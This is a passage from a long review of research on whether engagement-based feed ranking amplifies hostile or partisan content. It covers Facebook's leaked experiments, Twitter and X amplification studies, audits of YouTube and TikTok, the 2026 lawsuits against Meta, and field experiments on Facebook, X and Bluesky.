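Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero in September 2020, with no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short note on the *Washington Post* report by Merril and Oremus. So the company had spent about three years rewarding a signal of bad content that it could have dropped without losing engagement. The result does not prove that anger in general does nothing for engagement, because angry comments and reshares still counted in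 the ranking.

A stronger remedy did reduce engagement when Facebook tested it. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the company asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. The team trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, then demoted those posts. Objectionable content became less visible, and the internal summary called the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", meaning that people opened Facebook less often.

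The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it. The two tests suggest that a platform can reduce bad content somewhat without losing visits, but loses visits if it goes further. Roose and colleagues do not say how many visits the first version lost, so outsiders cannot judge how much traffic the company was protecting. "Bad for the world" also differs from toxicity, since users might apply the label to accurate reporting of a massacre. Fewer visits need not mean unhappier users, because in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a person can be better off closing the app sooner.

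Another leaked experiment suggests that ranking also filters out many posts users don't want to see. According to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, whose findings Social Media Today summarized, a Facebook researcher almost completely turned off News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users in February 2018. Those users engaged less and hid 50% more posts.

Concerns other than engagement also limited what Facebook would do. Staff built a detector for "hate bait", posts that break no rule themselves but provoke many hateful comments. Two people familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that Facebook restricted it to groups after its policy team found that applying it to pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, disputed this. He argued that the detector could punish publishers for their followers' behaviour, and that hostile users could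 get a page demoted by filling it with toxic comments. His second objection applies to any system that demotes posts because of the replies they receive.

Facebook did briefly make its feed calmer. Days after the US election in November 2020, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a secret score of news publishers' quality, which made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees asked to keep this "nicer news feed", but Rosen said Facebook had always meant it to be temporary. Spokesman Joe Osborne said the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on the time users spend on Facebook. This is consistent with Stepanov's memo, in which engagement was a condition for approval but not the only consideration.

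### Twitter's long-running comparison

Twitter's published studies are easier to assess than Facebook's leaked ones because they describe their methods. When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the reverse-chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, compared this control group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts with a random 4% of users who had the ranked timeline.

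The researchers defined amplification as the percentage by which reach in the ranked-timeline group exceeded reach in the control group. If 10% of ranked-timeline users saw at least one tweet from a party and 5% of the control group did, the party's amplification was 100%. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

A study tracked tweets from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. Twitter's ranking algorithm increased the reach of every major party. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party on the right gained more than its counterpart on the left. The gaps were biggest in Canada (167% for the right and 43% for the left) and the United Kingdom (176% and 112%). Germany showed no significant difference.

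When the researchers compared individual politicians, they found no significant link between a politician's party and how much the ranking amplified that person's tweets. The party-level advantage can still exist because politicians' audiences overlap. If the ranking shows two colleagues' tweets to the same extra readers, each colleague gains those readers, but their party's combined reach grows by less than the sum of the two gains.

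Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones, which counts against the idea that engagement ranking always favours extremes. The evidence from news outlets was more mixed. Partisan outlets on both sides gained more than centrist ones under one set of media bias ratings, but strongly left-wing outlets gained relatively little under another.

The study probably understates the full effect of ranking, because people in the control group still saw tweets and retweets from users whose own timelines were ranked. The ranking also kept changing, and Twitter had used the same experiment to improve it. The measure adjusts for the number of people in each group but not for how many tweets they viewed, so anyone who scrolls more will encounter more politicians. A politician's party also doesn't show whether a given tweet is abusive.

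In *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, Bandy and Lazovich (2023) used a month of data from November 2021 to measure how often people saw tweets that broke no rule but contained material such as insults or targeted cursing. These tweets made up a slightly smaller share of what people saw on ranked timelines, but people with ranked timelines saw more tweets overall, and so more abusive ones. With invented numbers, 5% of 1,000 tweets is 50 abusive tweets, while 4.5% of 1,200 is 54.

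The lower rate may be due less to the engagement ranking than to a filter that ran alongside it. According to *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022), Twitter scored English tweets for marginal abuse and did not recommend those above a threshold to people who did not follow the author. Bandy and Lazovich therefore tested the whole product, including its safety measures. An engagement ranking without such a filter could perform worse.

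The descriptive results also show that users who were more active saw more abuse, and saw it at a higher rate. This could mean that heavy users follow more combative accounts, or that hostile exchanges keep people active, but the data do not show which.

Outsiders cannot rerun either study because only Twitter had the control group, but they have found other ways to check the political result. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, collected data from users' feeds after Twitter was sold but before it was renamed X, and again found that right-leaning accounts reached wider audiences in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

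### Engagement targets in court

Recent US lawsuits over young people's use of social media have made some of the companies' internal targets public. Most of this evidence concerns time spent on the platforms, and little of it concerns hostile posts. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed Zuckerberg a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg had set a goal of increasing users' time by 12% the following year, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). WBHM's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* reports that another document described a goal of getting 10-year-olds to spend longer on Instagram, which has a minimum age of 13.

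Zuckerberg testified that he had later decided against giving teams specific goals for time spent. Most of the internal documents about time spent dated from 2017 or 2018, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. But Lanier presented a 2022 list of "milestones" that projected daily use of Instagram would rise from 40 minutes per person in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg replied, "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see," according to KQ2.

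A forecast is different from a goal, but the difference is smaller if managers report their success in the same units. In a 2022 performance review, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote that his main aim was to keep the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". Zuckerberg defended time as a measure by arguing that people do more of what they find valuable, an assumption that Kleinberg and colleagues use their model to question.

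Jurors saw YouTube's 2013 goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, according to Particle News, and YouTube executive Cristos Goodrow denied that the platform is designed to maximize viewing time.

In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial and both companies appealed in July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. US law shields platforms from responsibility for what their users post, and the plaintiff's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay. The verdict is therefore not evidence of whether ranking promotes hostility.

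In September 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about matters that included hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The case was mainly about data privacy, but the finding is a reason to give the company's public assurances less weight than its internal records.

The largest case, brought against Meta by a coalition of states, went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Former engineer Arturo Béjar testified that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety, according to *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (Ruwitch, 2026). Eight days into the trial, before a verdict, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. Daily Journal reports that the judge entered the agreement as a judgment the same day.

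Under the settlement described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will be able to choose a feed that is not personalized, and Meta must stop showing them how many likes or reactions posts receive. Hiding the counts removes one way young people could learn what attracts attention. An independent auditor with wide access to Meta's information will report regularly and may take concerns to the states, which could make the company's claims easier to check.

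The ranked feed remains the default. Josh Golin of the online safety group Fairplay told PBS he was disappointed that the deal did not turn recommendation algorithms off by default. At the trial, a lawyer for the states had pressed Mosseri on how few teenagers used Instagram's "take a break" feature, and an optional chronological feed may be no more popular.

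## Audits of what ranking algorithms show

An audit records what a deployed algorithm shows people and compares it with a baseline, without changing the algorithm. Researchers can do this without a company's cooperation, either by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that copies their feeds or by running automated accounts. Audits are the main way for outsiders to test the narrowest claim against engagement ranking, that it shows people more hostility than a neutral order would.

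### Choosing a baseline

Audits of social feeds usually compare the ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one, but the algorithm has already influenced which accounts appear in the chronological feed. People discover accounts in the ranked feed and follow them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which X users kept following such accounts after switching the algorithm off. Posts by authors who have learned what the ranking rewards also appear in both feeds. These effects make the two feeds more alike, so an audit probably understates what ranking has done over the years.

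The chronological feed has its own bias, toward accounts that post often. In the 2023 Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, the news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in participants' chronological feeds and only 14 times in their ranked feeds. Replacing news headlines with personal opinions could make a feed angrier even if the algorithm did not favor angry posts.

### Anger in Twitter's ranked feed

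Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while an overlay hid them, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Some took part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds.

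The table gives the main results. The last column gives effects in standard deviations (SD), so that effects measured on different scales can be compared. By convention, an effect of 0.2 SD is small and one of 0.8 SD is large. Here the SD measures how much participants' chronological feeds differed from one another.

| Outcome | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 SD |
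| Author's anger, political tweets (0 to 4) | 1.13 | 1.44 | +0.75 SD |
| Tweets expressing out-group animosity | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 SD |
| Change in reader's view of the out-group (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 SD |

The political tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm were angrier than those in the chronological feed, though the algorithm did not show people noticeably more politics. Readers detected at least slight anger in 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Anger rose by 0.47 standard deviations, which was only a fifth of a point on a five-step scale.

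In a study by Milli and colleagues, readers reported more happiness (0.12 SD) but also more anger (0.27 SD) with the ranked feed. The researchers had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies test whether their rankings bring people back.

Participants did not want to see 22% of the political tweets in their ranked feeds, compared with 16% in their chronological feeds. This is evidence against the idea that people simply prefer angrier posts, though participants still wanted to see most (56%) of the ranked political tweets.

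The ranked feed did not filter out opposing views either. For left-leaning users, it doubled the share of political tweets that leaned right, from 8% to 16%. Right-leaning users saw the same share of left-leaning tweets, 21%, in both feeds. People can therefore see more tweets from the other side and still come to think worse of it.

Elon Musk's account complicates these results. His tweets appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones, and made up roughly 8% of ranked tweets. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's reach, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of the right-leaning content shown to left-leaning users came from deliberate intervention rather than predicted engagement.

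*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026) audited TikTok's recommendations using automated accounts and found that they favoured Republican content. It then modelled what the feeds would have contained if visible engagement, such as views and likes, had been the only influence, and found that this engagement could not account for the skew.

The Twitter sample also limits how far the results apply. About 77% of participants leaned left, and 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national election survey. The audit covers two weeks, and X has since changed both its prediction model and its published weights.

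### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated an alternative feed based on stated preferences. They scored the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, giving 1 point for "yes, I want tweets like this", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. They broke ties at random.

This feed was much closer to the chronological one. The anger expressed by people posting was 0.11 SD above the chronological level instead of 0.47 SD, and out-group animosity was 0.05 SD above it instead of 0.24 SD.

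But the improvement over Twitter's ranking came almost entirely from removing the other side's tweets, including its attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. The simulated feed also did not significantly improve readers' opinions of their opponents compared with Twitter's ranking.

Steve Rathje and colleagues found in 2024 that American adults believe social media platforms amplify negative, emotional and hostile content, but want accurate, nuanced and educational material to spread instead. Yet when Milli and colleagues' participants judged individual tweets, their choices kept much of the hostility aimed at their opponents. This makes general surveys about social media harder to interpret, because people may object to divisive content in principle without recognizing it when it comes from their own side.

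Most of the problem went away when the researchers changed the simulation to break ties between equally scored tweets in favour of those without out-group animosity. Animosity then fell to 0.25 SD below its level in the chronological feed, and the feed no longer increased people's exposure to their own side. Participants rated the chosen tweets as highly as before. A platform could therefore reduce hostility without overriding what users say they want, at least when it has several equally welcome posts to choose from.

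The simulation used a very small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's own algorithm had selected. Civil posts from the other side may have been scarce in this pool, but a real platform could search for them. The loss of opposing views may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Amanda Agan and others, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

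It is less clear whether companies could rank this way in practice, because they have far fewer survey answers than clicks. But Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) experimentally compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more. But the second kind left them feeling that they had spent their time better, and more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A company that measures only immediate clicks would miss these benefits.

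### Personal values and X's feed

Whereas Milli and colleagues asked about individual tweets, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their values in general. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and measured how important each person considered 19 values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. A language model trained on human judgments then identified the same values in posts from the accounts those people followed. The researchers tested which values made a post more likely to reach X's ranked "For You" feed.

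X's algorithm favoured posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society. It demoted posts expressing care for others, dependability and concern for nature.

Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare people's stated values with the values expressed in posts on X. A score of 1 means that two lists rank the values in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. People's stated values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm amplified. So people had chosen accounts that broadly matched their values, and X's ranking tended to pick the posts that matched less well.

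The next table breaks the results down by party.

| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a repeat study | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but they sometimes reply to argue. X gave predicted replies a much larger weight than predicted likes, so the algorithm may have learned from these arguments to show people more posts they would argue with. If Democrats argue with opposing posts more often, or see more of them, this loop would affect them more.

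The evidence for the loop is thin. The analysis had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of these, or about 65, which is too few to establish a difference between the parties. Epstein and colleagues say that future work must test the mechanism. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein gave two possible explanations for the partisan gap, a surplus of right-wing posts and differences in how people react, and declined to choose between them.

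The main correlation also has more than one interpretation. The study appears to estimate a single pattern of amplification for all participants and compare it with each person's values. If so, the result means X's feed disfavored values many participants held, not that it was tailored to oppose each person's values. A general preference for right-wing posts could produce both this result and the gap between the parties.

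Some accounts of the study go beyond its data. For example, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. But in the data, people's likes and reposts matched their values and were far more common than replies. The study also did not measure hostility, and a post praising tradition can be polite.

The two audits' findings can both be true, because a feed can entertain people while reflecting their deepest values poorly. A person may enjoy a football clip, for example, that has nothing to do with those values. Participants in Milli and colleagues' audit slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, although they liked the political ones less.

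Ranking by personal values is technically possible. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people choose how much weight their feeds gave to different values, and tested these controls with groups of 141 and 250 people. The resulting feeds matched people's values and differed substantially from engagement-based ones. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become echo chambers of shared values, much as the simulated Twitter feed lost opposing views.

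### The dispute over YouTube

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* that YouTube might be one of the century's most powerful radicalizing instruments. She described recommendations that led from Trump rallies to white supremacist rants and from jogging to ultramarathons.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes filter bubbles from rabbit holes, two ideas often confused in this debate. In a filter bubble, viewers mostly get videos they already agree with. In a rabbit hole, the videos also become more extreme as people keep watching.

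Early evidence seemed to support the idea that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to increasingly extreme videos. In 2020 Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed nearly 6 million commenters across 349 channels and found that people who commented on milder channels at the edge of the far right were more likely to comment later on more extreme "alt-right" channels. But the researchers could not tell from comments whether recommendations or viewers' own interests led people to the alt-right channels, and they found no direct recommendations to them from mainstream news channels. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, found that most studies did not account for how recommendations vary with a user's history.

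Studies of real viewers suggested that demand helps explain who watches extremist videos on YouTube. A 2021 study by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues tracked the web browsing of a large representative sample and found that people often reached videos through links on other sites. A 2023 study by Annie Chen and colleagues found that few people watched extremist channels, and that those who did tended to subscribe to them already. These findings weaken the idea that YouTube radicalizes ordinary viewers in large numbers, although its recommendations may have first introduced subscribers to those channels.

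Automated accounts (sock puppets) let researchers hold the viewer's behaviour constant. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 of them for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Each account watched 100 videos from one of five political positions, for 30 seconds each, then followed up to 20 recommendations in a row.

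YouTube clearly tailored its homepage to the accounts' politics. The first video was very left-wing for 58% of the very left-wing accounts and very right-wing for 65.5% of the very right-wing ones. But recommendations hardly became more extreme as the accounts followed one to the next. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average recommendation moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing ones.

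Channels that the researchers classed as problematic, including conspiracy and extremist channels, never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations. But about a third of the accounts were shown at least one, as were up to 40% of the very right-wing accounts. The audit therefore gives both sides of the dispute some support, because such recommendations are rare but will still reach many people on a site with billions of users.

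A sock puppet that always follows recommendations cannot show what a real person would have watched without them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with "counterfactual bots". Groups of bots first copied a real user's YouTube viewing history. One bot then kept copying the user's choices while the others followed the recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users had, especially when those users watched a lot of it. When bots with an extreme history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon became more moderate too.

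Audits disagree about which way YouTube's recommendations lean politically. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) trained 360 new accounts, all posing as men in their thirties. In a 2022 study, Megan Brown and colleagues asked real users to follow recommendations from their own accounts and found a centre-right bias. The accounts had different histories, and researchers also classify videos in different ways, so neither result settles what a typical viewer sees. Researchers agree more about filter bubbles. *Consensus or conflict?*, a 2026 review of research on recommender systems, finds the evidence more consistent with users seeing a narrower range of content than with their being completely isolated from other views.

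Liu and colleagues tested whether slanted recommendations change opinions. They built a YouTube-like site with real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage, and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants chose up to five videos. After each one, some saw three recommendations from the same side and one from the other, while the rest saw two from each side.

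The slanted version changed what people watched. For example, the share of conservatives' choices that were liberal fell by 12 percentage points. But it had little effect on people's opinions. Most changes were indistinguishable from zero, and the largest clear shift was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and the increase had no detectable effect on their opinions.

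The experiments are good evidence against rapid mass conversion, but the two sets of recommendations they compared differed by only one video in four. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, so the experiments cannot rule out effects that build up over years or effects on a small, vulnerable group. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019, and critics may have been right about the earlier version.

Most of this research concerns ordinary YouTube videos. Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief vertical videos, plays one recommendation after another. Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms for YouTube*, compared the two formats, starting from videos about the territorial dispute in the South China Sea. Recommendations in Shorts moved more quickly toward engaging but less varied content. Earlier work they cite found that Shorts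 tended to drift from serious subjects to entertainment, almost the opposite of a political rabbit hole. Their software cleared its browsing history and never logged in, so the audit covers only what YouTube recommends without data on a user's viewing habits.

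## Experiments that switch engagement ranking on or off

Field experiments can test how a ranking algorithm changes the people who use it, which audits cannot do. They randomly assign real users to different feeds during ordinary use. Because the assignment is random, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the feed and not to the kind of people in each group.

Three large experiments have compared engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. Andrew Guess and colleagues ran one on Facebook and Instagram with Meta's cooperation, and Gauthier and colleagues ran one on X without the company's help. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), Brady, Doyle and colleagues built their own feeds on Bluesky, a smaller Twitter-like network that allows custom feeds. The last three rows of the table give the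 effects of engagement ranking relative to the chronological feed.

| | Facebook and Instagram | X | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Three months in 2020 | Seven weeks in 2023 | Eight weeks in 2024 |
| Participants | About 23,000 and 21,000 | 4,965 | 2,000 |
| Design | Some users lost the company's ranking | Some users switched the ranking on, others off | Users got one of three purpose-built feeds |
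| Exposure | Less political and untrustworthy content; more uncivil content on Facebook | More conservative and activist posts; far fewer from news outlets | More moral outrage and political content |
| Attitudes | No detectable difference | More conservative views on current issues, but only from switching on; no change in affective polarization | Users thought their network was more hostile to the other party |
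| Behaviour | More time on the platforms | More engagement and more conservative accounts followed, but only from switching on | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Guess and 16 other academics worked with Meta's researchers under terms that gave the academics a good deal of independence, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Meta could reject a research question or design only if it was illegal, impractical or a threat to privacy. It could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text.

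People switched from the ranked feed to a chronological one spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they saw less uncivil and hateful content, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The finding on incivility agrees with the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, which found more anger in the ranked feed. Facebook's ranking apparently reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources but increased exposure to uncivil posts.

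After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, in how far apart they stood on issues, or in political knowledge. This is good evidence that removing the ranking for a few months does not change people's politics in that time. It is weaker evidence that the ranking never influenced their politics, since most participants had presumably used it for years. The chronological feed also changed several things at once, and their effects may have cancelled out. For example, the extra political content could have pushed people apart while the drop in incivility brought them together.

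In a companion experiment, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change. They also knew less about the news, because more reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Facebook's data scientists had complained that misinformation was unusually common among reshares, which can be true even if most reshares are not misinformation.

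### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

Meta altered Facebook's usual ranked News Feed during this experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes, which Guess and colleagues did not report. Meta wanted to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election, when false claims of voter fraud were spreading. The temporary boost for mainstream publishers that some Facebook employees wanted to keep appears to have been part of this effort.

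Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election. They argue that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation.

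A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes explain only part of the ranked feed's advantage. If the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, a ranked feed of the same length would have contained 59. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's total by 24%, it would have contained about 78 without them. The changes would have had to cut untrustworthy content by about 41% to explain the whole gap.

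The correction could be too large, because the drop began on November 3, 40 days into a three-month experiment, and so affected only the later part. It could also be too small, because a surge in election misinformation may have hidden some of the changes' effect. The two teams also measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets' factual accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted every post from users with two or more reports against them.

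*Science* published a letter of reply from Guess and colleagues alongside the criticism, Courthouse News reports. Their original paper had cautioned that the results might have differed with another ranking system. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly announced changes to its algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

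The caution in the original paper addresses only part of the objection. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for the feeds Facebook ran in those months. But readers who do not know that one of those feeds changed midway cannot judge how far the result applies to other times. The findings on attitudes are open to the same doubt, because Facebook's ordinary ranking might have had effects that the emergency version did not.

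Bagchi and colleagues also note that researchers publicly register their plans before an experiment, but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. Any company that knows it is being studied could therefore improve its feed until the study ends. Bagchi and colleagues do not accuse Meta of doing this.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues tested only the effect of removing a ranked feed, while Gauthier and colleagues also tested the effect of adding one. In 2023, X users could choose between the ranked "For you" feed and a reverse-chronological one called "Following". The researchers used the survey company YouGov to recruit Americans who used X at least several times a month, and paid them to stay on one of these feeds.

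Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. Each person was then randomly assigned to one of the two feeds, so some switched the algorithm on, some switched it off and the rest kept their original feed. About 85% said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

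| Outcome after seven weeks | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritizes Republican policy issues | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching engagement ranking on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. A small sample can't explain the lack of significant effects from switching it off, because three times as many participants had started on the ranked feed as on the chronological one.

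The measure for Republican policy issues, which included inflation, immigration and crime, was 42.5% among people who switched the algorithm on and 37.8% among those who stayed on the chronological feed. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is below the usual threshold for a small effect. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

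Switching the algorithm on had almost no effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with. People can evidently move to the right on current issues without feeling colder toward the other party. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are harder to shift in a few weeks than opinions about current events.

A browser extension copied up to 100 posts from each of X's two feeds, ranked and chronological, for several hundred participants. Posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. The ranked feed was about 20% more likely to show conservative posts but only 3% more likely to show liberal ones. In the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), study co-author Roland Hodler calls the activists' posts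 "simplistic and often polarizing". But the study classified posts by political leaning and account type, not tone, so it does not show whether X's ranking favoured hostility.

The rightward shift may also be specific to X in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the platform, the period and the owner's preferences. An algorithm that promoted activists on both sides could produce no average shift, even if it moved many individuals.

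### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

Switching the algorithm on led participants to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists, which also changed their chronological feeds. At the end of the experiment, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in those feeds than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

Participants who had long used the ranked feed had probably found some of their favourite activists through it, and they still followed those accounts after it was switched off. They then saw more posts from news outlets on both the left and the right, but their opinions did not change.

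This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes, because they too removed the algorithm from people who already used it. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook became less politically polarized. Leaving removes the followed accounts and the ranking, but also everything else on Facebook, so the comparison doesn't isolate the role of followed accounts.

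The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but limited. Only 556 of the participants who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see which accounts they followed. Among them, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not.

Different kinds of people may also have chosen the two feeds. Users had to choose the chronological feed deliberately, and those who had done so were older, better educated and more interested in serious news. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such characteristics. They could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and how people respond to new content. A stronger test would switch off the algorithm and also remove the accounts people had discovered through it.

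### Three feeds on Bluesky

Companies controlled the ranked feeds in both of these experiments and could change them without notice. Brady and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the algorithms themselves. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

- An engagement-based feed, which resembled those of X and Meta.
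- A reverse-chronological feed.
- A "diversified extremity" feed, which gave less prominence to the most frequent posters and to posts likely to be toxic, and more to posts likely to lead to constructive discussion.

The engagement-based feed showed more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* puts the increase at about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election, so the 80% figure may apply only to moral outrage. This is strong evidence that engagement ranking favours angry political content, because the researchers knew exactly how each feed worked.

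The increases are relative, and toxic posts were not very common on Bluesky to begin with. Of the roughly 20 million posts the researchers analyzed, almost a quarter included political language, but only 6% were toxic.

The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based feed. According to Northwestern University, the diversified feed made toxic posts less likely to appear as well as reducing the influence of extreme users, so some of the improvement was by design. A reviewer of the original plan similarly wrote that measuring what each feed showed was "almost like a manipulation check", a test of whether the researchers had built what they intended. Kellogg Insight, however, reports that the algorithm only reduced the influence of extreme users and did not judge content.

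After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. A platform may therefore be able to limit its most extreme accounts without making the product worse. But enjoyment doesn't guarantee revenue, and Facebook rejected one of its own remedies because it led people to open the app less often.

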